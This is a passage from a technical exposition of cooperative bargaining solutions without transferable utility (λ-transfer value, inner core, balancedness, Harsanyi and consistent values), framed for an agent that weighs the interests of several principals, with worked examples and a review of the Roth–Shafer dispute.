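Aumann also gives a two-player game that has no value. Each player can get 0 alone. Together, they can reach only outcomes in which x_2 is negative and x_1 is at most −1/x_2², such as (−1, −1) or (−4, −½).

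| Outcome on the frontier | Supporting weights | Weighted payoffs | Shapley value of v_λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−¼, −2) | (4, 1) | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) |
| (−1, −1) | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) |
| (−4, −½) | (1, 16) | (−4, −8) | (−6, −6) |

Player 2's weighted loss is twice player 1's at every point of the frontier, but the Shapley value always splits the loss equally, so no weights satisfy the condition. Raising player 2's weight brings player 2's payoff closer to 0 and makes player 1's loss grow without limit, but the two weighted losses stay in the same proportion.

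The existence proof doesn't apply to this game, which Aumann calls "highly pathological", because the players do worse together than apart. The failure is harmless for an agent with several principals, because if every joint plan leaves both principals worse off than separation, the agent should let them separate and needs no weights.

### Several answers

Kohlberg and Neyman's solution is unique for two players, but there may be several solutions when there are more players. Kohlberg and Neyman compare this to a trading economy, which has a unique competitive equilibrium if utility is transferable but can have several otherwise.

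A high weight can also support itself. Suppose player 3 can produce 12 units for either player 1 or player 2, if that player takes part, but gets nothing from doing so. All three together can also choose a plan that pays (5, 3, 7) or one that pays (3, 5, 7), and they can pick among all these plans by lottery. Every other coalition gets 0. This game has at least three λ-transfer values:

| Outcome | Weights | v_λ for players 1 and 3 | v_λ for players 2 and 3 | v_λ(N) | Shapley value of v_λ |
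|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 7) | (3, 1, 3) | 36 | 12 | 39 | (15, 3, 21) |
| (4, 4, 7) | (7, 7, 10) | 84 | 84 | 126 | (28, 28, 70) |
| (3, 5, 7) | (1, 3, 3) | 12 | 36 | 39 | (3, 15, 21) |

Players 1 and 2 are in identical positions, yet the rule accepts weights that count either one three times as much as the other. A higher weight for player 1 makes the 12 units that player 3 could produce for player 1 count for more. This raises player 1's Shapley payoff, which then justifies the higher weight. Symmetry is a good reason to choose (4, 4, 7) here, but most games have no such symmetry.

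Aumann sees no reason why a theory of reasonable compromises should recommend only one. He compares the rule to civil law, where several laws may apply to one case and give conflicting results, and a judge has to choose among them. Courts in different places may decide identical cases differently, and appeal courts often overturn judgements. This makes law "multi-valued, not incoherent". Similarly, each set of weights is a criterion for comparing utilities, and it applies to a game if the players can reach the resulting Shapley payoffs.

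This is a good defence of the rule's consistency, but an agent would still need a way to pick one set of weights. A legal system has judges to settle such conflicts, whereas a group of principals may have nobody to choose between (3, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 3). Players 1 and 2 would each argue for the weights that favour them, so they would do better to agree on a tie-breaking rule before they know which answers the game has.

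A game can also have just one λ-transfer value without determining the weights. Suppose players 1 and 2 can divide 10 units between them, players 3 and 4 can divide another 10, and neither pair can affect the other. The λ-transfer value is (5, 5, 5, 5), with weights (1, 1, μ, μ) for any positive μ. The inner core doesn't determine μ either. The game gives no basis for comparing the two pairs, because no available plan benefits one pair at the other's expense.

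### Balancedness

Whether the inner core is non-empty depends on how much the smaller coalitions can achieve compared with the full group. As before, players can divide their time among coalitions, and a coalition S that works for a fraction γ_S of the time produces that fraction of its full-time output. By the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, a TU game has a non-empty core if and only if no such division of time produces more than v(N). A game that meets this condition is called *balanced*. The three-player game in which each pair can earn as much as the full group is not balanced, so its core is empty.

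Without transferable utility, this condition has two versions:

| Condition | What the full group must be able to reach |
|---|---|
| Scarf's balancedness | Any payoffs x for which every coalition in the division of time could give each of its members x_i |
| Cardinal balancedness | The time-weighted total of any payoffs the coalitions choose, even if they pay the same player different amounts |

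Cardinal balancedness requires Σ γ_S·V(S) to lie in V(N) for every division of time. It implies Scarf's condition, because a player who gets x_i in each of their coalitions still gets x_i in total when they divide their time among them.

Scarf proved in 1967 that his weaker condition guarantees a non-empty core, but it doesn't guarantee a non-empty inner core. Suppose there are three players, and each pair can produce 10 units for only one of its members. Players 1 and 2 can produce them for player 1, players 2 and 3 for player 2, and players 3 and 1 for player 3. The full group can use any of these plans, or a lottery over them. Each player gets nothing in one of their two pairs, so the only non-negative payoffs that all three pairs could give their members are (0, 0, 0). The game therefore meets Scarf's condition. But if each pair forms half the time, the players get (5, 5, 5) on average,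 while the full group has only 10 units to share.

The core of this game is large and includes the equal division of the 10 units, but the inner core is empty. The division (10/3, 10/3, 10/3) is the full group's best outcome only if all weights are equal, and each pair can then produce 10 but receives less than 7. With unequal weights, at least one player gets nothing, and some pair can always do better.

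Cardinal balancedness is the relevant condition because it is equivalent, as Shapley showed, to the λ-weighted game having a non-empty core for *every* set of non-negative weights. The inner core needs only *one* set of positive weights, so cardinal balancedness isn't necessary for it. Game A, for example, has an inner core at weights (3, 3, 1), although the core of its λ-weighted game is empty at equal weights.

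Game A doesn't even meet Scarf's condition, balancedness, because every pair can give its members their shares of (3, 3, 9) but the full group cannot reach that payoff vector. *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025) points out that balancedness is necessary and sufficient for a non-empty core in TU games but only sufficient in general NTU games.

### When the inner core is non-empty

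Cardinal balancedness alone doesn't guarantee an inner core either. It ensures that v_λ has a non-empty core for any λ, but the players may be unable to reach the payoffs in that core without transfers. The existence theorems add a condition to ensure that some positive weights make such payoffs feasible.

Qin proved in 1994 that the inner core is non-empty if the game is cardinally balanced *with slack*, meaning that the full group can make every player strictly better off than they would be under any division of time among the smaller coalitions. Inoue later proved that cardinal balancedness without slack is enough if the full group's frontier has suitable supporting weights. These weights, scaled to add up to 1, must all exceed the same positive minimum at every outcome that gives everyone at least their fallback and that the full group cannot improve on for all players at once.

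Each theorem covers some games that the other does not. Suppose each pair can earn 12 and all three players together can earn 18, with transfers allowed. The pairs can match the full group by each working half the time, so there is no slack and Qin's theorem does not apply. Inoue's theorem does, because equal weights support every efficient division of the 18 units. In the two-player game with the curved frontier, player 1's supporting weight falls to zero near (0, 12), so Inoue's condition fails. Qin's theorem applies there because cooperation can make both players strictly better off than they are alone.

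Game B is cardinally balanced, and equal weights support every division of its 100 units, so Inoue's theorem covers it as well. His condition also holds for trading economies in which more of any good always makes a person better off and utilities are continuous and concave.

Kern's paper gives another way to prove existence. It calls a game *cardinal-convex* if, for any coalitions S and T, V(S) + V(T) lies inside V(S ∪ T) + V(S ∩ T), where S ∪ T contains everyone in either coalition and S ∩ T contains those in both. Roughly, a player adds at least as much to a large coalition as to a small one. Kern proves that in such games any λ-transfer value with positive weights is in the core.

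It is also in the inner core. Taking weighted sums of both sides shows that

v_λ(S) + v_λ(T) ≤ v_λ(S ∪ T) + v_λ(S ∩ T),

and the Shapley value of a TU game with this property is always in the game's core. The weights that make the outcome equitable by Shapley's standard therefore also prevent any coalition from raising its weighted total by leaving. Principals whose game is cardinal-convex don't have to choose between the two rules. Game A is far from cardinal-convex. At equal weights, the pair of players 1 and 2 and the pair of players 1 and 3 are worth 24 together, while the full group and player 1 alone are worth only 12.

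### Inoue's example of an empty inner core

A three-player game of Inoue's shows what can go wrong when the game is cardinally balanced but the frontier has a level stretch:

| Coalition | Payoffs it can reach |
|---|---|
| Any single player | x_i ≤ 0 |
| Players 1 and 2 | x_1 ≤ 1, x_2 ≤ ½ |
| Players 1 and 3 | x_1 ≤ 1, x_3 ≤ 1 |
| Players 2 and 3 | x_2 ≤ 0, x_3 ≤ 0 |
| All three | x_i ≤ 1 for each player, and x_2 + x_3 ≤ 1 |

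Player 1 can get 1 with either partner, but never more. In the efficient outcomes in the core, player 1 gets 1 and the other two divide 1 unit between them in any way, with neither getting less than 0. No coalition can make all its members better off than they are in these outcomes, because any useful coalition includes player 1, who cannot gain.

The inner core is empty. With positive weights, players 1 and 3 must together have at least λ_1 + λ_3 in weighted utility. Neither can get more than 1, so both must get exactly 1, which leaves player 2 with 0. Players 1 and 2 then have a weighted total of only λ_1, but they could reach λ_1 + ½λ_2 by leaving together.

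A λ-transfer value does exist. At weights (7/4, 1, 1), players 1 and 2 together are worth 9/4, while players 1 and 3 together are worth 11/4, as is the full group. The Shapley value is (7/4, 3/8, 5/8), so the payoffs in the players' own units are (1, 3/8, 5/8). The full group can reach these payoffs because 3/8 + 5/8 = 1.

This outcome is in the core, but both pairs that include player 1 could help one member at no cost to the other:

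| Coalition | Payoffs at the λ-transfer value | Payoffs if it leaves | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players 1 and 2 | (1, 3/8) | (1, ½) | Player 2 gains 1/8 |
| Players 1 and 3 | (1, 5/8) | (1, 1) | Player 3 gains 3/8 |

No point in the core removes both objections, because satisfying player 2 takes ½ and satisfying player 3 takes 1, but they have only 1 unit to share. Whether these objections matter depends on player 1, who is indifferent between staying and leaving. If player 3 can offer player 1 even a small favour that the model leaves out, the agreement is likely to break down. If player 1 would stay when indifferent, the core describes stability better than the inner core, which is too strict.

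### What to do when there are no weights

An empty inner core is a good reason to check the sets V(S) first, since small details in them may be the cause. In Inoue's example, player 1 loses nothing by leaving. If player 1 instead loses a small amount c by leaving with either partner, the inner core is non-empty. It contains (1, ¼, ¾), for example, with weights (1, μ, μ) for any positive μ up to 4c.

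However, the new weights are very sensitive to c. If c is 0.01 and players 2 and 3 both get something, player 1's weight must be at least 25 times theirs. Player 1's λ-transfer weight only falls from 1.75 to about 1.73 times the others'. The principals should include an exit cost only if it is real and they can measure it. An invented cost would restore the inner core, but its size would determine the weights.

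Another option is to accept an approximate answer, in which coalitions could gain a little by leaving. In the original example, with weights (1, μ, μ), each pair that includes player 1 gets μ/4 less at (1, ¼, ¾) than it could alone, or ¼ less if the weights are equal. Minimising this shortfall would push μ towards zero, a weight that the definition excludes, so the principals would first have to set a lower limit for the weights.

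The core itself is a third option. Testing whether an outcome is in the core requires no weights, so the principals can choose a core outcome by some other standard and then read off its supporting weights. The outcome is efficient under those weights, but they no longer guarantee every coalition S at least v_λ(S). *Payoff-dependent Balancedness and Cores* (Bonnisseau and Iehlé, 2007) offers one way to choose. It replaces Scarf's condition with one in which the rates of transfer within a coalition can depend on the payoffs. It proves that the core is non-empty under this condition and identifies a core outcome at which these rates are in equilibrium. *Non-emptiness of the Fuzzy Core for Exchange Economies with Discontinuous Utility* (2026) uses the same result to select from the core.

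The core can be empty too. *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (Martínez Mori and Toriello, 2026) studies players who pool their resources to produce public goods that everyone in the coalition shares. In one example, three players have 1 unit of money each and can spend it on two goods. Each unit of the first good gives players 1 and 2 a utility of 2/3 each and player 3 −2/3, and each unit of the second gives everyone 1/3. Players 1 and 2 can get 4/3 each by leaving and buying only the first good, so a core outcome must give at least one of them 4/3 or more. Player 3 can then get at most 0, but can get 1/3 alone, so the core is empty. Martínez Mori and Toriello prove that the core is never empty if nobody dislikes any of the goods.

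Finding a core outcome can be hard even when one is certain to exist. *Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems* (2009) shows that the problem is PPAD-complete for balanced NTU games, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game. For their public-goods games, Martínez Mori and Toriello prove that deciding whether a given outcome is in the core is co-NP-complete, even with one resource and no disliked goods. Once a coalition that could do better is found, it can be checked quickly, but unless P = NP, no method can quickly certify in every case that no such coalition exists. An agent with many principals may therefore be unable to prove that no coalition of them could do better than its plan.

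Researchers have recently looked for practical methods despite these limits. Martínez Mori and Toriello show that the core of their games can be written as a mixed-integer programme, which combines linear constraints with yes-or-no variables. To maximise a chosen measure of social welfare over the core, they develop a cutting-plane algorithm, which adds constraints as it finds them violated. For TU games, *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (2025) approximates the core in polynomial time. An agent could apply that method to v_λ for a fixed λ, but would still need to search for λ.

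Martínez Mori and Toriello apply their algorithm to the Chicago bus system and warn that a stable plan can adversely affect who benefits. They show why with a smaller example in which three riders each pay $1 towards two bus lines. Two riders live downtown and can use either line, but the third lives in the suburbs and can use only the long, expensive one. The downtown riders can threaten to run the short line by themselves, so a plan they will accept may have to neglect the only line the suburban rider can use.

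## The Harsanyi value as an alternative source of weights

John Harsanyi's solution, from papers of 1959 and 1963, also selects comparison weights that make an outcome both equitable and efficient. It differs from Shapley's rule in how it treats the smaller coalitions. Shapley credits players 1 and 2 in the banker game with 100, because they can reach (100, 0) and then divide the total as if utility were transferable. Harsanyi credits them only with payoffs that they could actually reach and would be equitable between them at the current weights. At equal weights these payoffs are (20, 20), a total of 40.

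### Dividends

Harsanyi's procedure uses *dividends*. A dividend is an amount, in weighted units, that a coalition pays equally to each of its members. Given the sets V(S), the procedure is:

1. Guess a positive weight λ_i for each player.
2. Give each single player a dividend equal to their weighted fallback.
3. Go through the larger coalitions in order of size. Each member of S already has the dividends of all the smaller coalitions within S that include them. S now pays every member the same further dividend, ξ_S, which brings their payoffs exactly to the frontier of V(S).
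4. Do the same for the full group. This gives an outcome x.
5. Accept x if no feasible outcome has a larger λ-weighted sum. Otherwise change λ and start again.

After step 3, the payoffs x_i(S) that S would give its members satisfy

λ_i·x_i(S) = Σ ξ_T,

summing over every coalition T within S that contains player i. With equal weights, Games A and B give:

| Coalition | Dividend in Game A | Payoffs in Game A | Dividend in Game B | Payoffs in Game B |
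|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any single player | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 6 | (6, 6) | 20 | (20, 20) |
| Players 1 and 3 | 3 | (3, 3) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Players 2 and 3 | 3 | (3, 3) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| All three | −4 | (5, 5, 2) | 20 | (40, 40, 20) |

In Game B, the pair's dividend brings players 1 and 2 to 20 units each. The full group then has 60 units left to distribute, so each player, including the banker, gets 20 more.

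The last dividend in Game A is negative because the dividends from the three pairs total 24 units, but the full group can reach only 12. Players 1 and 2 each receive 6 from one pair and 3 from another, and player 3 receives 3 from each of two pairs. To remove the excess, each player gives back 4, which leaves (5, 5, 2). A lottery that picks the first plan with probability 7/9 and each of the other two with probability 1/9 achieves this result.

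Players 1 and 3 get only (3, 3) in Game A, although player 3 could get 9 without player 1 getting less. Player 1 cannot get more than 3, and a coalition has to give its members equal dividends, so the rule does not count the other 6 units that player 3 could get in this pair.

When members of each coalition receive equal dividends, any two players' departures change each other's payoffs by the same amount, because each player loses the dividends from the coalitions that contain both. In Game B, player 1's payoff would fall from 40 to 20 without player 3, and player 3's would fall from 20 to 0 without player 1. In Game A, each would gain 1 from the other's departure, with player 1 rising from 5 to 6 and player 3 from 2 to 3. Hart lists this equality among the properties that characterise the Shapley value in TU games. Harsanyi's rule keeps it in NTU games, in weighted units.

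Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that for any positive weights, steps 2 to 4 lead to exactly one outcome, provided the sets V(S) meet the usual conditions. Hart derives this outcome from a *potential*, which assigns each coalition S a number P(S), the sum of all the dividends within it. Player i's weighted payoff in the full group is P(N) minus the potential of the group without i. In Game A, the potential is 6 for players 1 and 2 together, 3 for each other pair and 8 for the full group, so players 1 and 2 each get 8 − 3 = 5 and player 3 gets 8 − 6 = 2.

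The two rules fail in opposite ways when the weights are wrong. Shapley's procedure gives payoffs with the largest possible weighted sum, but the players may be unable to reach them. Harsanyi's gives payoffs that the players can reach, but another outcome may have a larger weighted sum, as in two of these three guesses for Game A:

| Weights | Outcome after step 4 | Its weighted sum | Largest feasible weighted sum |
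|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, ½) | (4.5, 4.5, 3) | 10.5 | 12 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (5, 5, 2) | 12 | 12 |
| (1, 1, 2) | (5.4, 5.4, 1.2) | 13.2 | 21 |

Principals who have already agreed on comparison weights could leave out step 5. Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet studied the resulting *egalitarian solutions* in 1985. These solutions have an attractive property, which *Consistencia en Juegos sin Utilidad Transferible* (Romero Palacios, 2015) describes as their main axiom. When a coalition gains new options and the other coalitions' options stay the same, its members never end up worse off. However, the agreed weights no longer work as the agent's objective. If the principals agree on (1, 1, ½) in Game A, the egalitarian outcome is (4.5, 4.5, 3), but an agent that maximises the weighted sum at (1, 1, ½) will pick (6, 6, 0).

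Harsanyi's rule is also harder to compute with many principals. If every coalition chooses from a finite list of plans by lottery, finding one dividend takes only a small linear programme. But each coalition's dividend depends on the dividends of all the smaller coalitions within it, so the agent has to work through every coalition. With Shapley's rule, it could sample joining orders instead. Salamanca (2018) suggests that Harsanyi's value has received less attention because it is less tractable.

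### Hart's axioms

Hart (1985), in *An Axiomatization of Harsanyi's Nontransferable Utility Solution*, showed that axioms almost identical to Aumann's single out the Harsanyi value. The difference is in what a rule selects. Aumann's rules select payoffs for the full group. Hart's select a *payoff configuration*, which lists payoffs for every coalition, such as all the payoffs in one column of the dividend table. Non-emptiness and scale covariance mean the same in both systems, but the other axioms change:

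| Axiom | Aumann's version | Hart's version |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The selected payoffs are efficient for the full group. | Each coalition's selected payoffs are efficient for that coalition. |
| Conditional additivity | The sum of two selected outcomes is selected if it is efficient for the full group. | The sum of two selected configurations is selected if it is efficient for every coalition. |
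| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The full group can lose options it did not select. | Every coalition can lose options it did not select. |
| Unanimity | If only coalitions containing all of T have a unit to share, the full group splits it equally within T. | Every coalition that contains T does so, and the others pay nothing. |

The additivity axiom explains why Aumann's system excludes (40, 40, 20) in Game B. If we add a second game in which coalitions have nothing to share but can transfer utility one for one, (40, 40, 20) is still efficient for all three players in the combined game. The axiom would therefore require any rule that selects (40, 40, 20) in Game B to select it in the combined game too. But the combined game is a TU game in which players 1 and 2 are worth 100 together, and its Shapley value is (50, 50, 0).

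Hart's axiom doesn't apply to this case, because the sum of the two configurations is inefficient for the coalition of players 1 and 2. They had agreed on (20, 20) for themselves, which is no longer efficient once they can divide 100 units freely. The choice between the two systems depends on whether an agreement among all the players should survive a change that would make a smaller coalition renegotiate its own. If coalitions' options matter because the players could fall back on them, Hart's condition seems more reasonable.

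His version of independence is easier to doubt. Suppose players 1 and 2 in Game B can no longer get more than 20 each without player 3. The Harsanyi value stays at (40, 40, 20), while the λ-transfer value moves from (50, 50, 0) to (40, 40, 20). So player 1's ability to get 100 in the pair does not affect the Harsanyi value. That is sensible if player 2 would never agree to (100, 0), but an unequal option can still matter in bargaining, for instance as one prize in a lottery between the two.

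Hart's theorem assumes smooth frontiers without level stretches. Game A violates this assumption because every pair's frontier has level stretches and a corner, such as the one at (3, 9) for players 1 and 3. Tilting the level stretches slightly and rounding the corners would give a nearby game that satisfies the assumption and has almost the same dividends at equal weights.

Hart conjectures that Shapley's rule, which gives more weight to the full group, may be better suited to games with many players. If so, Harsanyi's rule would be better suited to committees and small groups of institutions.

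### When a Harsanyi value exists, and when there are several

The existence argument again uses a fixed point. Harsanyi proved in 1963 that his solution exists if the possible payoffs are bounded and the full group's frontier has no corners, and he suggested treating a frontier with corners as the limit of smooth ones. *λ-transfer and Harsanyi NTU values* (1991) gives a more general existence theorem, with particular attention to degenerate solutions. Harsanyi's rule has the same problem with zero weights as Shapley's, because the two rules coincide when there are two players. A player who can help another but cannot gain from any plan still gets all the weight.

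Romero Palacios notes that the answer is unique when the full group's feasible set is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat frontier. The slope of the frontier then fixes the weights, and the dividends for those weights lead to one outcome. Games A and B have frontiers with edges, so this result doesn't cover them, but equal weights are still the only positive weights that pass step 5 in either game.

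With three or more players and a less regular frontier, there can be several answers. In an earlier example, player 3 could produce 12 units for player 1 or for player 2 without gaining anything, and all three could choose between (5, 3, 7) and (3, 5, 7). That game had three λ-transfer values. It has only one Harsanyi value, (4, 4, 7), because a pair that cannot give player 3 anything pays no dividend. Now change the game so that player 3 and either partner can get 6 each. The Harsanyi rule then has at least three answers too:

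| Outcome | Weights | Dividend of players 1 and 3 | Dividend of players 2 and 3 | Dividend of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 7) | (3, 1, 3) | 18 | 6 | −3 |
| (4, 4, 7) | (7, 7, 10) | 42 | 42 | −14 |
| (3, 5, 7) | (1, 3, 3) | 6 | 18 | −3 |

A higher weight for player 1 increases the weighted value of player 1's 6 units. This raises the pair's dividend, which in turn justifies the higher weight. Weights can therefore be self-justifying even when the smaller coalitions' payoffs are feasible.

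The original version of this game also shows that two rules can agree on an outcome but disagree on the weights. Shapley's rule supports (4, 4, 7) with weights (7, 7, 10), whereas Harsanyi's supports the same outcome with weights (7, 7, 4). Both sets of weights make (4, 4, 7) efficient because it lies on an edge of the feasible set. An agent that used these weights for a new decision would value player 3's interests two and a half times as much under Shapley's rule as under Harsanyi's.

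### The consistent value

Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen proposed a third value in papers of 1989 and 1992. They wanted a *consistent* rule, meaning that if some players leave with the payoffs the rule gives them and the rest apply it again to what remains, the rest get the same payoffs as before. Romero Palacios recounts that Maschler and Owen found a three-player game in which no efficient, symmetric outcome that is independent of the units of utility meets this requirement. They settled for consistency on average over the groups of players who might leave.

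Their *consistent value* lets every coalition use its own exchange rates, taken from its own frontier, and then averages the payoffs over joining orders. For three players whose fallbacks are 0, one can compute it by treating each player as equally likely to join last. The first two players get what the rule gives them as a pair, which is the Nash solution, and the last player gets whatever the full group can add.

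| Last to join | Payoffs in Game A | Payoffs in Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | (0, 3, 9) | (100, 0, 0) |
| Player 2 | (3, 0, 9) | (0, 100, 0) |
| Player 3 | (6, 6, 0) | (50, 12.5, 37.5) |
| Average | (3, 3, 6) | (50, 37.5, 12.5) |

In Game B, players 1 and 2 get (50, 12.5) as a pair, because that maximises the product of their payoffs when player 1 gives up four units for each unit player 2 gains. In Game A, the consistent value is equivalent to picking each of the three plans with equal probability.

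Romero Palacios found that a rule can have the consistency Maschler and Owen were looking for if it selects payoffs for every coalition, as in Hart's axioms. On games where the full group's feasible set is a half-space, the Harsanyi value is then consistent, and so is Shapley's λ-transfer value under a matching definition of the game the remaining players face. Consistency alone is therefore not a reason to prefer the Maschler–Owen value.

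A stronger argument for it comes from bargaining. Hart and Mas-Colell (1996), in *Bargaining and value*, model negotiations in which chance picks one player to propose payoffs for the group, and everyone else has to accept. If someone refuses, the same group tries again with probability ρ. Otherwise the proposer drops out and gets 0, and the rest continue without them. A player therefore accepts any offer worth at least ρ times what they expect from the present group plus (1 − ρ) times what they would expect without the proposer. With ρ = 0.9, Game B works out as follows:

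| Proposer | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 55 | 33.75 | 11.25 |
| Player 2 | 45 | 43.75 | 11.25 |
| Player 3 | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Average | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 |

When player 3 proposes, for example, player 2 has to get 0.9 × 37.5 + 0.1 × 12.5 = 35, because players 1 and 2 would continue as a pair if player 3 dropped out. In general the average comes close to the consistent value only as ρ approaches 1, but in Game B the two are already equal at ρ = 0.9.

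The same model gives the Shapley value in TU games and the Nash solution when only the full group can achieve anything. *Bargaining and value* also proves that, within a certain class of variations on the procedure, any that leads to the Shapley value in TU games must lead to the consistent value in NTU games. Outside that class, however, *Finite Horizon Bargaining and the Consistent Field*, by Gomes, Hart and Mas-Colell, shows that if bargaining has a fixed last round, the players' payoffs need not approach the consistent value, even when there are many rounds and delay barely reduces payoffs.

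Ju and Vidal-Puga designed a different procedure, in which players speak in random order and each either proposes a plan that sets payoffs for every coalition or joins an existing plan. No player is ever excluded. If the players end up divided among several plans, they usually start again, but with a small probability each group has to carry out its own plan alone. As that probability goes to zero, the expected payoffs approach Shapley's λ-transfer value. Ju and Vidal-Puga list a comparable model for the Harsanyi value as an open question. An agent's principals could therefore justify the Harsanyi value by a standard of fairness, but so far not by a similar account of how self-interested bargainers would reach it.

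### All the answers for Games A and B

The λ-transfer, Harsanyi and consistent values use the same formula for the full group in both games, where utility trades one for one on the part of the frontier that matters:

x_i = ⅓·[v(N) − what the other two would get as a pair + what i would get in each of i's two pairs].

They differ only in the payoffs they assume for the pairs. The table shows these payoffs for the pair that matters most in each game:

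| Rule | Players 1 and 3 alone in Game A | Outcome in Game A | Players 1 and 2 alone in Game B | Outcome in Game B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ-transfer value | (6, 6), on paper | (4, 4, 4) | (50, 50), on paper | (50, 50, 0) |
| Harsanyi value | (3, 3) | (5, 5, 2) | (20, 20) | (40, 40, 20) |
| Consistent value | (3, 9) | (3, 3, 6) | (50, 12.5) | (50, 37.5, 12.5) |
| Core | – | (6, 6, 0) | – | Every division of the 100 units with x_1 + 4x_2 ≥ 100 |
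| Inner core | – | (6, 6, 0) | – | Divisions that give player 3 nothing, or give player 1 nothing and player 2 at least 25 |

In Game A, player 3 always gets two-thirds of the payoff the rule assigns to player 3 in a pair, which is 9, 6 or 3 depending on the rule. In Game B, the banker gets a third of the amount that, under the rule, players 1 and 2 could not achieve without help. That amount is 37.5, 0 or 60 units.

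None of the three values is in the core of Game A, because they all give players 1 and 2 less than the 6 each they could get by leaving. Harsanyi's comes closest, with 5 each. All three values are in the core of Game B, but only Shapley's is in the inner core. In *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, Hart (1985) computed the Harsanyi solutions for Alvin Roth's original examples and argued that they agree much better with intuition than Shapley's do. This claim is still disputed.

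The three values give different outcomes but the same weights, which are equal in both games. So if the principals want the Harsanyi value in Game A, they have to give the agent the outcome, or the lottery that produces it, along with the weights. On a curved frontier, different outcomes generally have different supporting weights, so the choice of rule would also affect the agent's objective.

### A rediscovery, and the worry about threats

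Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on AI alignment, arrived at Harsanyi's solution independently in a series of posts on the Alignment Forum. Diffractor started from Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai's *CoCo value* (short for cooperative–competitive), which applies to two players who can pay each other. It splits any such game into one where the players' interests are the same and one where they are exactly opposed. As in Harsanyi's modified characteristic function, each player gets half the best joint total, plus or minus half the advantage one of them would have in a contest.

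For example, Alice and Bob can each sell hot dogs at a beach or at an airport. The beach has twice as many customers, Alice sells twice as much as Bob, and both lose half their profits if they choose the same place. They earn the most together when Alice goes to the beach and earns 200 while Bob goes to the airport and earns 50. In a contest, both would go to the beach, where Alice would earn 100 and Bob 50, giving her an advantage of 50. She therefore gets ½·(250 + 50) = 150 and Bob gets 100, so she pays him 50 to stay at the airport.

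When the players have no money, Diffractor invents a currency and prices their utilities in it using the weights that support an efficient outcome. That outcome is a solution if the CoCo value at those prices gives the players exactly what the outcome already gives them, so no payments are needed and the currency doesn't have to exist.

Using these weights only for the full group would give the λ-transfer value with threats. Diffractor judged that this takes too little account of coalitions, and added a requirement that each smaller coalition use the same method and weights to divide what it would get in a contest against everyone else. Diffractor then discovered that Harsanyi had published an equivalent solution in 1963. Harsanyi had described the division within each coalition as giving members equal weighted gains over a suitable fallback, while Diffractor had described it as giving them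 their Shapley payoffs. Diffractor proved that the two descriptions always select the same outcomes.

In the follow-up post, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor objects to this result because everyone's payoffs depend on contests in which each coalition tries to maximise its own utility minus its opponents'. Such a contest is harmless between hot-dog sellers, but states or powerful AI systems could end up preparing to do terrible things to each other. Players who expect this solution also have an incentive to develop worse threats.

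One reader replied that the ugliness may be misleading. If people care about each other, their utilities already include that concern, so hurting an opponent also lowers the threatener's own utility. Existing morality may also be part of a bargain that people have already struck, in which case imagining all the threats feels repellent because it means imagining that bargain dissolved. Neither point would make the solution wrong as an account of ideal bargaining. But an agent's principals may not care about each other, and then the reply does not address the incentive to prepare threats.

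A reader's objection to Diffractor's proposed alternative shows why removing threats is harder than it sounds. Bob has baked some bread that he can only give to Alice or throw away. Throwing it away would hurt Alice and gain Bob nothing, so it counts as a threat. Under a rule that disregards threats, Alice gets the bread for a cent, and no baker could live on that price. Bob could negotiate before he bakes, when refusing saves him flour and work, but then the same refusal can be a threat or an ordinary seller's right, depending on when the bargaining takes place.

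The timing of commitments also matters in formal bargaining models. In *Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2010) study a procedure in which proposers commit to threats. When utility is transferable, the procedure yields solutions such as the Shapley value. They find that without transferable utility, a list of what each coalition can achieve may not describe the situation adequately, even in standard exchange economies.

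However, the problem with threats comes from the contests, which equal dividends don't require. Principals can also compute the Harsanyi value from sets V(S) based on the outsiders' best replies, so threats that would also hurt the threatener earn no reward.

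## When the rules disagree, and the dispute over the λ-transfer value

In Game A, the λ-transfer value gives each player 4, while the inner core gives 6 each to players 1 and 2 and nothing to player 3. Game theorists argued about such conflicts in *Econometrica* for most of the 1980s. The dispute began in the March 1980 issue, where Alvin Roth and Wayne Shafer each published examples in which the λ-transfer value looks unreasonable.

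### Roth's objection

Players 1 and 2 both like (6, 6, 0) best in Game A, and they can carry it out without player 3, who can't offer either of them more. Roth concluded that a rule that selects anything else seems inconsistent with rational play. He made the same objection to the Harsanyi value, which is (5, 5, 2).

The objection becomes stronger when player 3 has less to offer. Let c be the most that player 3 can offer a partner, which is 3 in Game A. The second and third plans then give payoffs of (c, 0, 12 − c) and (0, c, 12 − c).

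| Player 3's best offer (c) | λ-transfer value | Harsanyi value | Efficient core outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 4, 4) | (6, 6, 0) | (6, 6, 0) |
| 3 (Game A) | (4, 4, 4) | (5, 5, 2) | (6, 6, 0) |
| 5.4 | (4, 4, 4) | (4.2, 4.2, 3.6) | (6, 6, 0) |

At equal weights, every plan is worth 12 whatever c is, so the λ-transfer value does not depend on c. Even when c is 0 and nobody has a reason to work with player 3, the rule gives player 3 a third of the total.

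### Shafer's traders

In *On the Existence and Interpretation of Value Allocation*, Shafer (1980) found a similar problem in an ordinary exchange economy. Traders 1 and 2 need two goods in equal amounts, like left and right shoes, so each one's utility is the smaller of the two amounts they hold. Trader 3 can use either good without the other, and their utility is half the total amount they hold. For some small ε, trader 1 owns 1 − ε units of the first good, trader 2 owns 1 − ε units of the second, and trader 3 owns ε units of each.

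At equal weights the coalitions are worth:

| Coalition | Goods it owns | v_λ |
|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 or trader 2 alone | 1 − ε of one good | 0 |
| Trader 3 alone | ε of each | ε |
| Traders 1 and 2 | 1 − ε of each | 1 − ε |
| Trader 3 with trader 1 or trader 2 | 1 of one good and ε of the other | (1 + ε)/2 |
| All three | 1 of each | 1 |

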